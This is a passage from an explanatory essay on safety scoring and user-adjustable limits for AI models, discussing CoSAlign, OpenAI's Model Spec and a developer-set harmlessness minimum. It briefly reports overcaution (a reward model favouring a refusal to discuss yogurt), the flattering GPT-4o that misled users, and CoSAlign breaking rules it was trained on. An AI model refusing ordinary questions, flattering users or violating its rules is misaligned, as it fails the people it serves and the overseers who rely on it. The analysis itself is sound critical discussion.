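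The overall score can rise even when a model breaks the rules more often. It multiplies each response's helpfulness by 1 if the rules allow the response and by −1 if they don't, then averages the results. A violation therefore cancels out one equally helpful acceptable answer, so enough additional helpful, acceptable answers can outweigh the added violations.

This affected a separate test, in which one person judged responses to 200 prompts under five sets of rules. CoSAlign scored 0.597, and 8% of its responses were helpful but forbidden. A less helpful model scored 0.580 after every forbidden response was filtered out using human judgements. Zhang and colleagues judge that CoSAlign did better, but a developer who required a minimum level of safety might reasonably choose the other model.

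### A minimum that users cannot lower

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets rules for the company's models, aims to give users as much freedom as is "safe and feasible". It contains fixed rules as well as defaults that users or developers can override. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the safety rule takes priority if a user asks for help making a bomb, but if a user asks the model to make fun of them, that request should generally override the default against abuse.

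Combined with ChatGPT's style settings, this gives a design in which the developer fixes a minimum on safety and users choose freely above it. In the terms used for preference vectors, the model would pick

the response with the highest weighted score, among those with harmlessness of at least m

where m is the developer's minimum.

Suppose three answers about how thieves steal cars have the same scores as the wine-stain responses, with harmlessness in place of brevity. A gives detailed instructions and scores (0.9, 0.2), B describes general methods and how to prevent them and scores (0.6, 0.6), and C is a refusal that scores (0.2, 0.9). A minimum harmlessness score of 0.5 removes A. Users with a weight on helpfulness above 3/7 then get B, and those with a lower weight get C. Among users who would have received A, the loss in weighted score grows with the weight on helpfulness. For a user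 with a weight of 0.9, the score falls from 0.83 to 0.60.

A developer could get the same result for this question by capping the weight on helpfulness at 0.5, but the cap would not work for every question. If a detailed answer to another question scored (0.9, 0.4), its weighted score at the cap would be 0.65, which is higher than B's 0.60. The user would get an answer below the minimum even though the weight was within the permitted range. The *Anarchist Cookbook* responses suggest that this can also happen with a real model.

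The minimum also has to apply to each response, not just to the average. A model that gives A and C equally often has an average harmlessness of 0.55, which meets the minimum, but half of its answers contain detailed instructions for stealing cars.

Even a well-designed minimum depends on accurate scores. The harmlessness model that rewarded a refusal to discuss yogurt would let that refusal through, and a model that scored dangerous answers too highly would let those through. CoSAlign's violations show that a model can also break a rule it has been trained to follow. A separate filter can catch some of these failures, but it also blocks some acceptable answers.

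Users could try different lengths, tones and levels of caution, provided the responses still meet the developer's minimum safety requirement. They could also ask for more safety than the developer requires, as a parent might for a child. Stricter settings need less supervision than looser ones, but they can still do harm if they make the model refuse ordinary health questions.

### Who decides the minimum

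One objection is that the developer then makes part of the choice for the user. In the car example, a user with a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness wants A, but the developer has ruled it out. People also disagree about where the minimum should be. A rule against alcohol in stories might suit one publisher and seem absurd to another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that defining safety raises the question of whose values should count.

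The minimum restricts users more than it restricts the developer. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the document, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that whoever controls the highest level of authority can change the other rules. Restricting access by occupation gives the developer still more power, because it has to decide which occupations qualify and what counts as proof. A hobby chemist with a legitimate question might have no way to qualify.

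The main reply is that other people bear some of the harm. If someone uses detailed instructions to steal a car, its owner suffers the loss but has no say in how the assistant is adjusted. The user's preference vector reflects the owner's interests only as much as the user cares about them. An earlier version of the Model Spec listed preventing serious harm to "our users or others" as one of OpenAI's aims, and harm to others is the clearest justification for overriding a user's choice.

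This reply supports strict limits on help with bombs better than it supports limits on flattery or blunt advice, because the main risk from those is usually to the user. An adult who asks the model to make fun of them can accept that risk, but a child may not be able to, which is a reason to let a parent choose the setting. Some cases fall between bomb help and flattery. The flattering version of GPT-4o mainly misled the person using it, but a model that fuels anger and urges impulsive action can also harm its user's family or colleagues.

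Harm to third parties justifies a minimum, but it doesn't determine how high the minimum should be or show that a company should set it alone. Zhang and colleagues call for ongoing, transparent public discussion. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to include "broader, democratic feedback" in ChatGPT's default behaviour. But users can override many defaults, so public input would matter more for the rules they can't change.
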